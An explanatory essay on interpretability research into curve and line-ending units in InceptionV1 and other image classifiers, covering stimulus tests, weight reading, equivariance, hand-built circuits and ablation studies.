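A high index could come from either a line-ending unit or a curve unit. A curve unit may have inhibitory weights where a straight line would leave the path of its preferred arc, so lengthening the line would reduce the unit's response. The tests below therefore compare straight lines with arcs and corners.

| Drawing | A line-ending unit | A curve unit |
|---|---|---|
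| straight line that grows at one end only | shows which end carries the inhibition | similar change at either end |
| long line with a gap | recovers if the gap covers an inhibitory zone | stays well below its response to an arc |
| line that stops, against an arc with equal ink | prefers the line, or responds about equally | clearly prefers the arc |
| the same arc after a half turn | responds about equally | responds much less |
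| corner with one fixed arm and one that turns | responds for most positions of the turning arm | responds most when the corner resembles its preferred arc |

Lengthening a line at only one end distinguishes a unit that signals the end of a line from one that responds best to short lines. In the invented example, a long line that stopped at the edge of the short field produced a response of 25, against 40 for a 20-pixel line. If it had stopped at the exact centre, S would have been 25 and L 20, giving a response of only 5, less than for an unbroken line. The experimenter therefore has to try several stopping points before concluding that a unit is insensitive to line endings. A unit with inhibition at only one end can also indicate which way the line was heading when it stopped.

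The gap test checks whether the inhibition comes from a particular place. Removing 10 pixels from the line where it crosses an inhibitory zone should restore much of the response, even though the line resumes further on. Removing 10 pixels from the middle of the line should lower the response. If both gaps have the same effect, the unit may be inhibited by large amounts of ink, wherever the ink is.

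The comparison with equal ink can use a 45-pixel line that enters a 3b unit's receptive field from one side and stops near the centre, and a 45-pixel arc with its midpoint at the centre. However, both ends of the arc are inside the receptive field and could excite a line-ending unit. A solid disc with a radius of 60 pixels avoids this problem because it is wider than the receptive field, so its edge can cross the field as a curve without ending inside it. If the disc and a short straight line excite the unit equally, the unit is probably responding to the absence of a long straight line.

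A corner combines a change of direction with the ends of two straight sides. If a straight continuation inhibits a unit, the unit should respond as soon as the turning arm leaves the straight path, and the direction of the turn should matter little. Researchers found that some groups of V4 neurons prefer curves and others prefer corners, and that these shapes differ mainly in smoothness, so the drawings should include rounded corners.

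Some of these results already exist for 3b:379. The photographs that inhibit it most contain arcs that bulge away from its preferred direction, whereas a unit that only detected "not straight" would respond to an arch and a U alike. The ten curve units also respond more strongly as a drawn angle becomes rounder. These findings rule out the simplest end-stopped unit as an explanation, but they do not show how the ten units respond to short straight lines, because the published maps varied orientation and curvature, not line length. In 3a and conv2d2, the half-turn test is less decisive because the curve units there also respond weakly to opposing arcs. A clearly stronger response to the preferred arc than to the opposing one would favour the curve label.

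### Suppression that has nothing to do with line ends

A longer line also adds contrast to the image, and some mechanisms reduce a unit's response whenever there is more contrast nearby. In the brain this is called surround suppression. A common way to model it is divisive normalisation:

R = 100 · D / (10 + N)

where D is how strongly the line drives the unit and N is the total activity around it. Suppose that the best line gives D = 10 and N = 10, so that R is 50. A longer line adds nothing to D but raises N to 40, and R falls to 20. The index is 0.6, although the formula has no inhibitory zone for lines and treats all activity in the surroundings alike.

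This can be detected with two drawings of the unit's best line, one with a few marks added beyond the line's ends and the other with the same marks beside it. General suppression should reduce the response to both, whereas inhibition specific to a continuing line should depend on whether the marks lie beyond the ends and share the line's orientation.

InceptionV1's normalisation probably doesn't cause end-stopping at the scale of the 3b units. The normalisation step before 3a divides each channel by the activity of other channels at the same position, and those conv2d2 channels have receptive fields 19 pixels wide. Once a line extends past such a field at both ends, lengthening it doesn't change the divisor there. If a 3b unit's response keeps falling as a line grows from 40 to 90 pixels, the weights must be the main reason. Batch normalisation, which many later networks use, divides by fixed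 constants after training, so it cannot make a response depend on line length.

### Line endings in networks that predict

The best-documented end-stopping in artificial networks comes from models that predict their input. In 1999 Rao and Ballard argued that end-stopped cells in V1 signal prediction errors. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the brain can predict the middle of a long line from the parts on either side. The cells respond when a short line doesn't match that prediction.

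Lotter, Kreiman and Cox tested this idea in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (2018; journal version 2020). They used PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of video from a car-mounted camera. Each of its four layers contains units that predict the layer's input and others that carry the difference between prediction and input. PredNet was not explicitly trained to respond to line ends.

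The researchers found each channel's best orientation with small striped patterns, then presented bars of different lengths at that orientation and summed the responses over ten time steps. They computed the same index as above and multiplied it by 100. On average, the error units in the layer they compare with V1 responded less to long bars than to shorter ones, and so did the units that supply the input to be predicted. When the researchers cut the feedback from the layer above, this suppression fell by a median of 16% in the error units and 33% in the input units. Earlier experiments had found a similar effect in macaques after cooling V2, which sends feedback to V1.

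The experiment shows that training can produce end-stopping and that feedback accounts for part of it, but it is weaker evidence about line-ending units. The units that make the predictions showed little length suppression on average, and the bars were all straight, so the results do not distinguish line-ending units from curve units. The mechanism also does not apply to InceptionV1, which has no feedback connections. If a feedforward classifier contains end-stopped units, its weights have to produce the inhibition directly. Positive weights to line units in the middle of the filter and negative weights to the same units at its ends would be enough.

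### Line endings in image classifiers

For classifiers, the most direct evidence comes from an optical illusion. In *Abutting Grating Illusion*, Fan and Zeng (2022) filled a figure and its background with identical thin stripes, but shifted the stripes inside the figure by half a cycle. The figure's outline then consists only of stripe ends. People see a clear contour there, although no continuous edge exists. Fan and Zeng applied the method to handwritten digits and 160 object silhouettes, and tested 109 pretrained models on the silhouettes, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

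Most of the models did little better than guessing. Models trained with DeepAugment, which distorts the training images by running them through other networks with altered weights, did much better. When Fan and Zeng visualised the early layers of the better models, they found activity that closely resembled end-stopping and filters that looked like the wiring neuroscientists had proposed for end-stopped cells.

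This evidence is promising but weaker than the evidence for curve detectors. A filter's appearance suggests how its unit would respond to lines of different lengths, and a tuning curve would confirm it. A border between two shifted gratings could also excite a unit that detects changes in texture. DeepAugment may have changed much besides end-stopping in these networks, so their better performance could have another cause. A model that fails on the illusion may still have line-ending units, because its later layers may not combine those units' responses into a contour.

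*A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception of abutting grating illusory contours* (2025) continues work on the illusion. A network designed to detect such contours could show which mechanisms are sufficient for this, but not whether ordinary classifiers learn them.

### Candidates in InceptionV1

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" sorts the network's first 1,056 units into groups, some of which are natural candidates for the tests above. The conv2d2 groups include corner detectors and units for lines that diverge. The 3a groups include a very small one for line ends, but its description covers lines that turn sharply as well as lines that stop. The tests would resolve this ambiguity.

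These groups are much less well established than the curve family in 3b. The researchers called their groups ad hoc and said they had spent only a few minutes on some units. They relied mainly on photographs, connections to neighbouring layers and optimised images, which do not distinguish line-ending units from curve units. The line and corner units in conv2d2 also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their preferred shape, and later layers often seem to use the angle and triangle units in 3a simply to detect several edges at once.

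No line-ending unit in InceptionV1 has evidence as strong as the 800 hand-labelled photographs for the curve unit 3b:379 or the response maps for its family. Measuring length tuning would be an easy first step because it needs only a few dozen drawings per unit, but the comparison arcs have to curve noticeably within the layer's receptive field. In conv2d2, where the receptive field is 19 pixels wide, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by less than a pixel, so only a much tighter arc can show whether a unit responds to a line bending or ending.

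## Reading the weights and rebuilding the detector by hand

Unit 3b:379 responds to arcs that bulge one way but not to arcs that bulge the other way. This selectivity must come from its weights, just as end-stopping in InceptionV1 would have to come from the weights. Every weight in a trained network can be inspected, whereas neuroscientists rarely know how strongly one cell excites or inhibits another.

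### Weights as a small picture

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) fix one input channel and one output channel, which leaves a small grid of numbers that can be displayed as a picture. A 5×5 filter gives a grid of 25 cells, each showing how strongly the earlier unit, when active at that offset, excites or inhibits the later one.

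Readers can't interpret the grid without knowing what the two units detect, so Voss and colleagues place each unit's feature visualisation next to the grid, much as a programmer gives a variable a readable name. If the earlier unit is labelled wrongly, the weights will be misread. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision.

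Each 3b unit has one such map for each of the 256 channels in 3a, which is too many to read. The usual shortcut is to rank the channels by the overall size of their maps, √(Σ W²), and start with the largest. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lets readers see any unit's 50 strongest connections to the layer before and the layer after, so they can check whether the researchers picked flattering examples.

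### Multiplying out the bottleneck

All 30 curve-related units of 3b are in the 5×5 branch, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, so no direct weights link them to 3a. Writing A for the weights of the branch's compressing step and B for those of its 5×5 filter, the branch computes

u(h, q) = max(0, β(h) + Σ A(h, c) · x(c, q))

z(p) = b + Σ B(h, d) · u(h, p + d)

where h runs over the 32 compressed channels, c over the 256 channels of 3a, d over the 25 cells of the filter, and β and b are biases. Leaving out the max turns the two steps into a single weighted sum, with weights

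W(c, d) = Σ B(h, d) · A(h, c)

summed over h. These are the maps that researchers display. They are easier to read than A and B separately, since 32 channels have to carry information from 256 and, as Voss and colleagues point out, such channels often respond to several unrelated things.

Leaving out the ReLU can make the map overstate inhibition, even when the sign of the displayed weight is right. Suppose a compressed channel has no bias, a weight of +1 from an early arch unit and −1 from a fur unit, and the curve unit gives that channel a weight of 2. Multiplying the weights gives +2 for the arch and −2 for fur. But fur alone drives the channel below zero, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the curve unit's input doesn't change. Fur lowers the curve unit's response only where an arch is also present.

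Over longer distances the error can hide a connection completely. Voss and colleagues compute weights across several layers by backpropagation, replacing each non-linear step with the nearest linear one. They found that this fails for 3b:345, a boundary detector that responds to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. Unit conv2d2:89 strongly excites some of the units that supply 3b:345 and inhibits others, but these effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the connection seems to vanish. Multiplying a curve unit's weights all the way back to the pixels would cause a similar problem. Many conv2d1 units add up pairs of edge filters that are negatives of each other, so the pixel weights would largely cancel even though both edges excite the unit. It is safer to read the circuit one layer at a time, or to compute the derivative for a particular image, which accounts for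 which ReLUs are active.

### From edges to arcs

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah summarized the circuit in a few steps. Edge filters form "proto-lines", these form lines and early curves, and those form the curve detectors of 3b. At each step, units in the earlier family have positive weights along the tangent of the shape the later unit detects. For instance, a line unit adds up edges that lie end to end at the same angle, while a curve unit adds up short pieces whose angle changes steadily along the arc.

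Other inputs explain some of the properties that the drawn stimuli revealed. Some conv2d2 units respond to several nested arcs with the same orientation and increasing radii. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Detectors*, 2020) believe that these units help later ones respond to curves of many radii. Others respond to an edge with short lines sticking out of it and contribute to the later preference for combing. The preference for a change of colour across the curve probably starts with the line units. A horizontal line unit has positive weights from units that detect a colour contrast across the line, whatever the hues, and negative weights from units that detect a contrast along it.

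Researchers have most closely examined the connection from the early curve units in 3a to the ten curve units in 3b. Olah and colleagues found that two units with the same orientation are connected by strong positive weights in the shape of the arc, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. An early curve unit can therefore excite the later one from any point along the arc, if its own small arc runs along the same tangent. Between units with opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

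When the two orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on one side of the arc, because the arc's orientation changes along its length. The cells of the map are 8 pixels apart, so the outermost column is 16 pixels from the centre. At that distance, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels has turned by about 15 degrees, so an early unit whose preferred orientation differs by 15 degrees fits the arc better there than in the middle.

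By the same arithmetic, an arc of that radius bulges by only about 2 pixels, a quarter of a cell, across the full width of the map. The outline of a single map is therefore too coarse to specify the curvature precisely. Much of the precision must come from the curvature preferences of the early units and from how the weights shift from one early unit to the next along the arc.

### Scoring three shapes

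A toy example shows how the excitatory and inhibitory maps work together. It exaggerates the bend to make it visible on the grid. Suppose a 3b unit prefers arches and has the following weights from an early arch unit, with zeros in the top and bottom rows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
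| Row 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

An arch that passes through the five cells marked 4 excites the early arch unit to a level of 1 in each, so it scores 5 × 4 = 20. A straight line along row 3 excites the early unit less, say to 0.4, and scores 0.4 × (4 + 4 + 4 − 1 − 1) = 4. A U passes through the same three middle cells but has its ends in row 2. Curve units in 3a respond weakly to opposing arcs, so this example uses a level of 0.2 for the U, which scores 0.2 × 10 = 2.

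This map puts the three shapes in the right order, but the U still has a positive score. We add a second map, from an early unit that prefers U-shapes, with −3 in the five arch cells and 0 elsewhere. This early unit responds at 1 to the U, 0.4 to the line and 0.2 to the arch. The bias is −1.

| Shape | From the early arch unit | From the early U unit | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
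| arch | 20 | −3 | 16 | 16 |
| straight line | 4 | −3.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| U | 2 | −9 | −8 | 0 |

The pre-activations follow the same order as those of the photographs sorted for 3b:379. The example also suggests why the 3b units lack the weak second response that the early units have. The early arch unit still responds to the U, but the early U unit responds more strongly and cancels the arch unit's response.

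Without the inhibitory map, the scores would be 19, 3 and 1, so the unit would respond weakly to lines and to the U. Setting the corresponding weights of a real curve unit to zero should have the same effect. If the response to opposing arcs did not rise, this account of the inhibition would be wrong or incomplete.

### One template for many orientations

Reading the maps of ten units separately would be slow, but they are largely rotated copies of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this with the mathematical notion of equivariance. A function f is equivariant if

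f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every transformation g in some set. Here x is the image around one position, f(x) lists the responses of the ten curve units, and g on the left rotates the image by a multiple of 36 degrees. On the right, g moves each response along to the next unit or units in the circle. Rotating the image thus has the same effect as relabelling the units.

For this to hold, the weights need a matching symmetry. If R is a rotation, a is an early unit, and b is a later one, then

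W(R a → R b, R d) = W(a → b, d)

where R d is the rotated cell of the map. The weight depends on how the two units are oriented relative to each other, and the picture turns with them. Olah and colleagues illustrated this with four curve units at 90-degree intervals. Each had positive weights from the early unit with its own orientation and negative weights from the opposite one, and both patterns rotated from one unit to the next. They acknowledged choosing these four for their clean weights and even spacing. Steps of 90 degrees also suit a square grid, which maps exactly onto itself at those angles and at no others.

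Ten early units and ten later ones are connected by 100 weight maps, but only ten would be different if the symmetry were exact. Shah estimated a reduction of about 50-fold for the whole curve circuit, from 50,000 weights to the equivalent of about 1,000. Ten rotated copies explain a factor of ten. Larger families in earlier layers could reduce the number further, since about a quarter of conv2d2's 192 units are line detectors and a few templates might describe most of them. The 50-fold figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

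The symmetry is only approximate. The ten units are unevenly spaced. Olah and colleagues also warn that one member of a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which a reader who studies only the template would miss. A quick check is to rotate one unit's map by the difference in orientation and subtract it from the other unit's map, since any large remainder needs its own explanation.

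Olah and colleagues also used the symmetry to make a prediction. If the families in InceptionV1 really consist of rotated copies, similar families should appear in a network designed to have such copies. They trained one, roughly modelled on InceptionV1, in which half of the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be unaffected by rotation. Its 3b layer contained curve detectors, boundary detectors and units for parted fur. The result is encouraging, although the researchers said the network's accuracy was abysmal because they had not tuned it. They also recognised the matching families from their appearance, so the result supports the existence of the families more than the details of their wiring.

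It is less clear why an ordinary network develops this symmetry. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant, and its parameters are identifiable in a suitable sense, then some choice of parameters gives the same function with every layer equivariant. The paper offers this theorem as an explanation for the symmetric weights that training produces. The explanation fits mirror symmetry better than rotational symmetry. A photograph of a dog keeps its label when flipped left to right, and InceptionV1's middle layers contain many mirrored pairs of units. But a photograph classifier doesn't have to treat an upside-down dog like an upright one, so the rotational symmetry of the early layers probably has another source. One possibility is that photographs contain edges and arcs of every orientation.

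### Units that use the curve detectors

A unit's outgoing weights show which later units depend on it and at what positions, so they provide another check on its label. Olah and colleagues name circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature among the features that later units build from curves. The ten curve units are in layer 3b, so only later layers can use them. The spiral and circle units in 3b must instead use the curves from 3a.

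Circle units are the easiest to read. A circle's contour bulges upwards at the top, rightwards on the right, and so on. A circle unit in 4a should therefore have positive weights from the upward curve unit in the top cells of its map, from the rightward unit in the cells on the right, and likewise for the other directions. If every arc bulges towards the middle instead, the shape resembles a four-pointed star with sides that curve inwards. Olah and colleagues call units for this shape evolutes. Both kinds of unit exist in 4a, and earlier layers use the same wiring to build small circles from small curves.

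This is fairly strong evidence for the label and the orientation together. If 3b:379 were a clock detector, units for wheels and dials might well have positive weights from it, but there would be no reason for those weights to lie on one side of the circle, or for the other nine units to occupy the remaining sides in order. The check is less able to rule out a second, unrelated meaning, because a few later units that use 3b:379 to detect fur, for example, could easily be further down the list of connections than anyone looked. The later units were also labeled using the same methods as 3b:379, so their labels are not fully independent of the one being tested.

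### Rebuilding the circuit

The most demanding test is to write the weights from scratch. If the description of the circuit is right, following it should produce a working curve detector. Olah did this with a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, and Cammarata extended the network for *Curve Circuits*, published in January 2021. According to Shah, the weights were set without looking at those of the original network, and the new network has around 50,000 parameters. The first five layers of InceptionV1 have about 675,000 weights, calculated from their filter sizes.

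Nobody types in 50,000 numbers one by one. A program can calculate them from a few geometric rules, and an invented rule for the last step shows how. Let α be the orientation of an early curve unit and θ that of the later one. For each cell d of the map, let ψ be the direction in which the later unit's preferred arc bulges at the point nearest to the cell, and let δ be the distance from the cell to the arc. Then set

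w(α, θ, d) = k · cos(α − ψ) · exp(−δ² / 2s²)

The cosine is 1 when the early unit matches the arc at that point, 0 when it is 90 degrees off and −1 when it is opposite. The exponential confines the weights to a band around the arc. The radius and the constants k and s determine all 2,500 weights between ten early and ten later units. The rule also produces the lopsided maps described above, because an early unit that is 15 degrees off gets its largest weights where the arc has turned by 15 degrees.

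The handwritten units in *Curve Circuits* nearly match the learned ones on drawn curves. But the handwritten network does not handle varied colours and textures as well as InceptionV1 does, so it could not simply replace the learned units on photographs, where a curve may be the edge of a striped cushion against a patterned wall.

This outcome shows that the geometry of tangents is enough to produce the tuning for radius and orientation. Tolerance of colour and texture needs additional circuitry, which in InceptionV1 includes the colour-contrast and texture units that feed into the shape units at several layers. That circuitry may account for many of the weights that the handwritten version leaves out.

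### What a working copy proves

Because the program did not copy the learned weights, its success shows that the researchers' description is complete enough to implement. The description had to determine 50,000 weights, which a vague phrase such as "combines edges into curves" would not do.

It is harder to show that InceptionV1 detects curves in the same way. Engineers had long designed curve detectors by several different methods, so a working detector does not show which method the network learned. The match on drawn curves is limited evidence, because the most striking feature of the learned units' response map, its triangular shape, follows from the geometry of arcs, and almost any detector tuned to orientation would reproduce it.

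Comparing the handwritten network with InceptionV1 is more informative if it tests behaviour that another design would not share. One could show both networks angles, short lines and arcs with a gap. A better test would be to damage both in the same way, for example by removing the inhibition from opposing early curves, and see whether their responses change alike. The weight maps already provide some evidence that InceptionV1 uses the proposed mechanism, since they show the expected tangents and inhibition. But neither the maps nor the handwritten network shows that this mechanism accounts for everything the learned units do.

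### The long tail of small weights

Multiplying out the bottleneck gives each curve unit 256 × 25 = 6,400 weights from 3a, most of them small. A researcher who studies only the 50 strongest channels leaves the other 206, with 5,150 weights, unread. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much these small weights matter.

The effect of these weights depends on whether they act together. Suppose each of the 5,150 weights has a size of 0.05, half are positive and half negative at random, and every input has a level of 1. Their sum would typically be about 0.05 × √5,150, or 3.6, which is small compared with the toy arch's 16. But an image that activated only the inputs with positive weights would add 2,575 × 0.05, or about 129. Real images can't activate inputs that selectively, because the same pixels drive many of them. Still, weights that hardly matter for most photographs could add up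 to a large response to a rare photograph, or to an image that someone has altered to produce that response.

Grouping the weights into a few components can make the tail manageable. Voss and colleagues found that a small number of components often captures much of the variation in the weights of a unit, and sometimes of a whole family. But a component can mix unrelated things and no longer corresponds to a unit with its own ReLU, so its effect on the network is harder to work out. They also thought that networks trained to have few connections might avoid the problem, but considered it speculative to apply conclusions from such networks to ordinary ones.

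A researcher can measure the tail without understanding it. For each of many photographs, they can add up the contributions to 3b:379 from only the line and curve units of 3a and compare the total with the full pre-activation. If the two agree closely, the unexplained weights matter little on ordinary images. If they differ, the photographs with the largest differences are worth inspecting, since a second meaning of the unit would most likely appear there.

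## Ablating the units to see what depends on them

The weights from the ten curve units of 3b to the circle units of 4a show that the circle units can use the curve units, but not that ablating the curve units would change any photograph's label. Other units may carry the same information, or later layers may give the curve units little weight. To find out, a researcher has to ablate the curve units and run the same photographs again.

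### What to put in the unit's place

Researchers usually ablate a unit by setting its output to zero, but for some units zero is an extreme value. Suppose a unit's output u stays between 6 and 10 on every photograph, and a later unit computes max(0, 8 − u), which therefore never exceeds 2. If a researcher sets u to 0, the later unit jumps to 8 at every position in every image, and the layers above receive a value they never received in training. Some of the resulting errors come from that value rather than from losing whatever u represented.

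Setting a curve unit to zero is less likely to create an unnatural state, because zero is usually its normal value. Unit 3b:379, for example, is silent at about 89% of positions. The state is unnatural only where a suitable curve is present, because other units still respond to the curve while 3b:379 does not. Removing all ten curve units makes this worse, since the rim of a plate would then excite line and boundary units but no curve unit anywhere along its length.

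In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting units to their average activation did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. One likely reason is that a usually inactive unit rarely takes its average value.

| Replacement | What later layers receive from 3b:379 | Main risk |
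|---|---|---|
| zero | no curve anywhere | other units contradict it where a curve is present |
| mean | a faint curve at every position | the signal resembles a texture of arcs |
| median | the same as zero, since the unit is silent at most positions | the same as zero |
| resampled: the unit's responses to another photograph | a realistic pattern that doesn't match the image | false curves do damage of their own |

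Both zero and resampled replacement are worth running because they have different faults. If only resampled replacement lowers accuracy, the false curves it introduces are probably the cause.

### How much to remove

Removing one unit at a time underestimates the importance of units whose functions overlap. Suppose a network labels a photograph "wall clock" when the evidence for that class reaches 10, and it has a group of curve units and a group of numeral units, each of which contributes 12. Removing either group leaves 12, so the label stays the same, but removing both leaves 0 and the network no longer applies the label. A researcher who only removed the groups separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

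Layer 3b has several possible backups of this kind. Neighbouring curve units respond to some of the same arcs. *Curve Detectors* also describes "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two orientations and help fill the gaps between the ten curve units. The other branches of 3b take input from the early curve units of 3a, so information about curves can reach 4a without passing through the family. Removing all ten units together eliminates only the first of these backups.

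A researcher can also cut a single connection, such as the one from the upward curve unit to one circle unit in 4a. Like 3b, 4a compresses its input before applying its larger filters, and many units share the compressed channels, so cutting the curve unit's weight to one of those channels would affect all of those units. The researcher can instead run 4a twice, once with the curve unit intact and once with it set to zero, and take only the circle unit's value from the second run.

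### Where to look for the change

Circle units provide the most direct test of what depends on curve units. If a circle unit detects the top of a circle using input from the upward curve unit, removing that curve unit should weaken the circle unit's response to an arc at the top of its receptive field and leave its response to an arc at the bottom almost unchanged. This tests the connection between the two units, regardless of whether circles affect the classifier's output.

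Accuracy on particular classes shows whether the final labels depend on the units. Overall accuracy is much less sensitive, because a 20-point drop in one class lowers the average over 1,000 classes by only 0.02 percentage points. The network's loss also reflects its confidence, so a change in loss can reveal effects too small to change any label.

### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to ask whether units that prefer one class are more important than others. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For each unit they calculated

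selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average response to the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The researchers then set each unit to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the loss on test images changed.

A unit's selectivity barely predicted how much damage removing it did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units, or through the images that activate them most, might be misleading.

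This doesn't bear directly on curve units, because an early unit that serves hundreds of classes will have low class selectivity however sharply it is tuned to curves. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, where ablation also did the most damage. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. The closest evidence on feature selectivity comes from a 2018 study by Ukita, which *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) summarises. Ukita found that removing units with strong orientation selectivity hurt accuracy more than removing units with weak selectivity.

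In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues removed more and more units in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the removals harmed the five that generalised best less than the five that generalised worst. A network that generalises well should therefore depend little on any one unit, and a small loss from removing 3b:379 would be unsurprising whatever the unit detects.

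### Damage to particular classes

Removing a single unit can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on some classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They silenced single units in AlexNet and ResNet18 by setting the units' weights and biases to zero, and recorded accuracy separately for each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

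In that network's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units, when removed one at a time, each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 percentage points. Each class had 200 test photographs, so a 10-point drop means 20 fewer classified correctly, which is unlikely to be chance. The results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because removing the more selective units again tended to lower overall accuracy less, even though it lowered accuracy more on the most affected class.

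Zhou and colleagues also tested whether individual units differ from random combinations of units. They rotated a layer's activations into as many random combinations as it had units, set one combination to zero, and rotated back. Removing an individual unit concentrated the damage on particular classes more than removing a random combination did.

The researchers also removed units in groups. For each scene class, they repeatedly removed the unit in the last convolutional layer whose removal would lower that class's accuracy most. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing units at random made almost no difference. This comparison may overstate the importance of the chosen units if the same photographs were used both to choose them and to measure the drop in accuracy, since some units will look important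 on those photographs by chance.

The training method affects what ablation can find. Batch normalisation and dropout, which silences units at random during training, both reduced the damage that removing one unit did to any class. When Zhou and colleagues silenced half the channels of the last convolutional layer in each training batch, single units there became much less important and units in the layer below became more so. InceptionV1 has no batch normalisation, so removing a single curve unit may reveal its role more easily there than in a later network.

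Removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to learn it. *Selectivity considered harmful* makes this point about class selectivity, and it also applies to curve units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units did more damage early in training than later. Curve units could similarly help a network learn and matter less afterwards, though nobody seems to have tested this.

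### Removing connections instead of units

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, reversed the usual procedure. They chose a unit and removed connections below it to find a small set that could still produce its responses. Their best score for a connection was

S = the average over positions of |a · ∂f/∂a|

where a is the amount the connection contributes at one position and f is the response of the chosen unit. The product estimates how much f would change if a fell to zero.

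They ranked the connections by their scores on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and measured how well each unit's responses in the pruned network correlated with its original responses. They tested 60 units in each of several networks, including an Inception model, and kept between 99% and 0.1% of the relevant connections. Ranking connections by scores based on derivatives worked better than ranking them by the size of their weights.

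In an AlexNet retrained to rely on fewer connections, each of the 896 units in the last three convolutional layers needed only about half of its connections to keep a correlation above 0.99 with its original responses. Some needed far fewer. Unit conv3:56 of AlexNet had 12,864 incoming connections, and 13 were enough to reproduce its responses closely. The strongest of these mainly detect a magenta dot to the right of the centre, although the unit's feature visualisation looks much more complicated.

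Correlation is a lenient test. If pruning halved every response, the correlation would still be 1, but later layers would receive a much weaker signal.

The case closest to curve detection is conv4:53, an AlexNet unit that responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues tested it on quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations, then kept only the connections most important for its response to one of them. The pruned unit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same orientation, but no longer to arcs at other orientations. When they repeated this for an arc at a different orientation, the two sets of connections shared less than 10% of their members. Drawings of right-angled corners inhibited the unit, again through largely separate connections for different orientations.

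This fits the idea that AlexNet detects circles by combining separate detectors for arcs of each orientation, as InceptionV1 appears to do in 4a. However, the experiment shows which connections are sufficient for a response, and other sets might also be sufficient. It also doesn't test whether any of AlexNet's classifications depend on its circle unit.

The same method could test the purity of 3b:379. Hamblin and colleagues applied it to a unit that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders. Connections that preserved the response to terriers did not preserve the response to cylinders, and vice versa. As a control, they split the mixed photographs into random halves, and the connections found for each half worked equally well for both. For 3b:379, a researcher could compare arcs from clocks with arcs from other objects. If the unit detects curves in general, the connections that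 preserve one response should preserve the other.

### Results from 2025

Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extended pruning from single units to whole categories in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*. They scored the connections in AlexNet for each of its 1,000 categories. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's result on their accuracy measure. Accuracy often rose at first as they removed connections, and the median peak was 188% of the original value, with 13.3% of the connections left. They suggest that the full network uses inhibition to manage competition between interfering pathways. If so, removing useful units can also correct some errors, so an ablation study should count gains as well as losses.

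*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows why random controls are essential. The study looked for circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, rather than units, in vision transformers, and removed each feature by setting its activation to its median. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, removing the chosen circuits from a standard vision transformer eliminated 99.6% of the score for the target class, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Removing random circuits eliminated 78.1%, so most of the damage did not depend on which features were removed.

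The study also found that removing features in one layer lowered the activations of later features in the same circuit by 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. Researchers could similarly ablate curve units and measure how much the activations of circle units change.

To choose the circuits, the study estimated each feature's effect from derivatives instead of removing the features one by one. The estimate for an activation u is

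(u − u′) · ∂m/∂u

where u′ is the replacement value and m is the class score. With a replacement of zero, this is the quantity inside the score that Hamblin and colleagues used. It allows a researcher to screen many units cheaply, but it assumes that the class score changes in proportion to u. That assumption fails when the change switches a ReLU on or off, so the important cases still need a real ablation.

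### Has anyone removed the curve family?

No published study appears to report how removing the ten curve units affects InceptionV1's classifications. *Curve Detectors* mentions "circuit editing to ablate neurons behavior" as a technique that came out of the work, but gives no accuracy result. The 2025 transformer study found curve features in the second layer of a vision transformer and used tuning curves to support that label, but its ablation tests removed whole circuits for a class.

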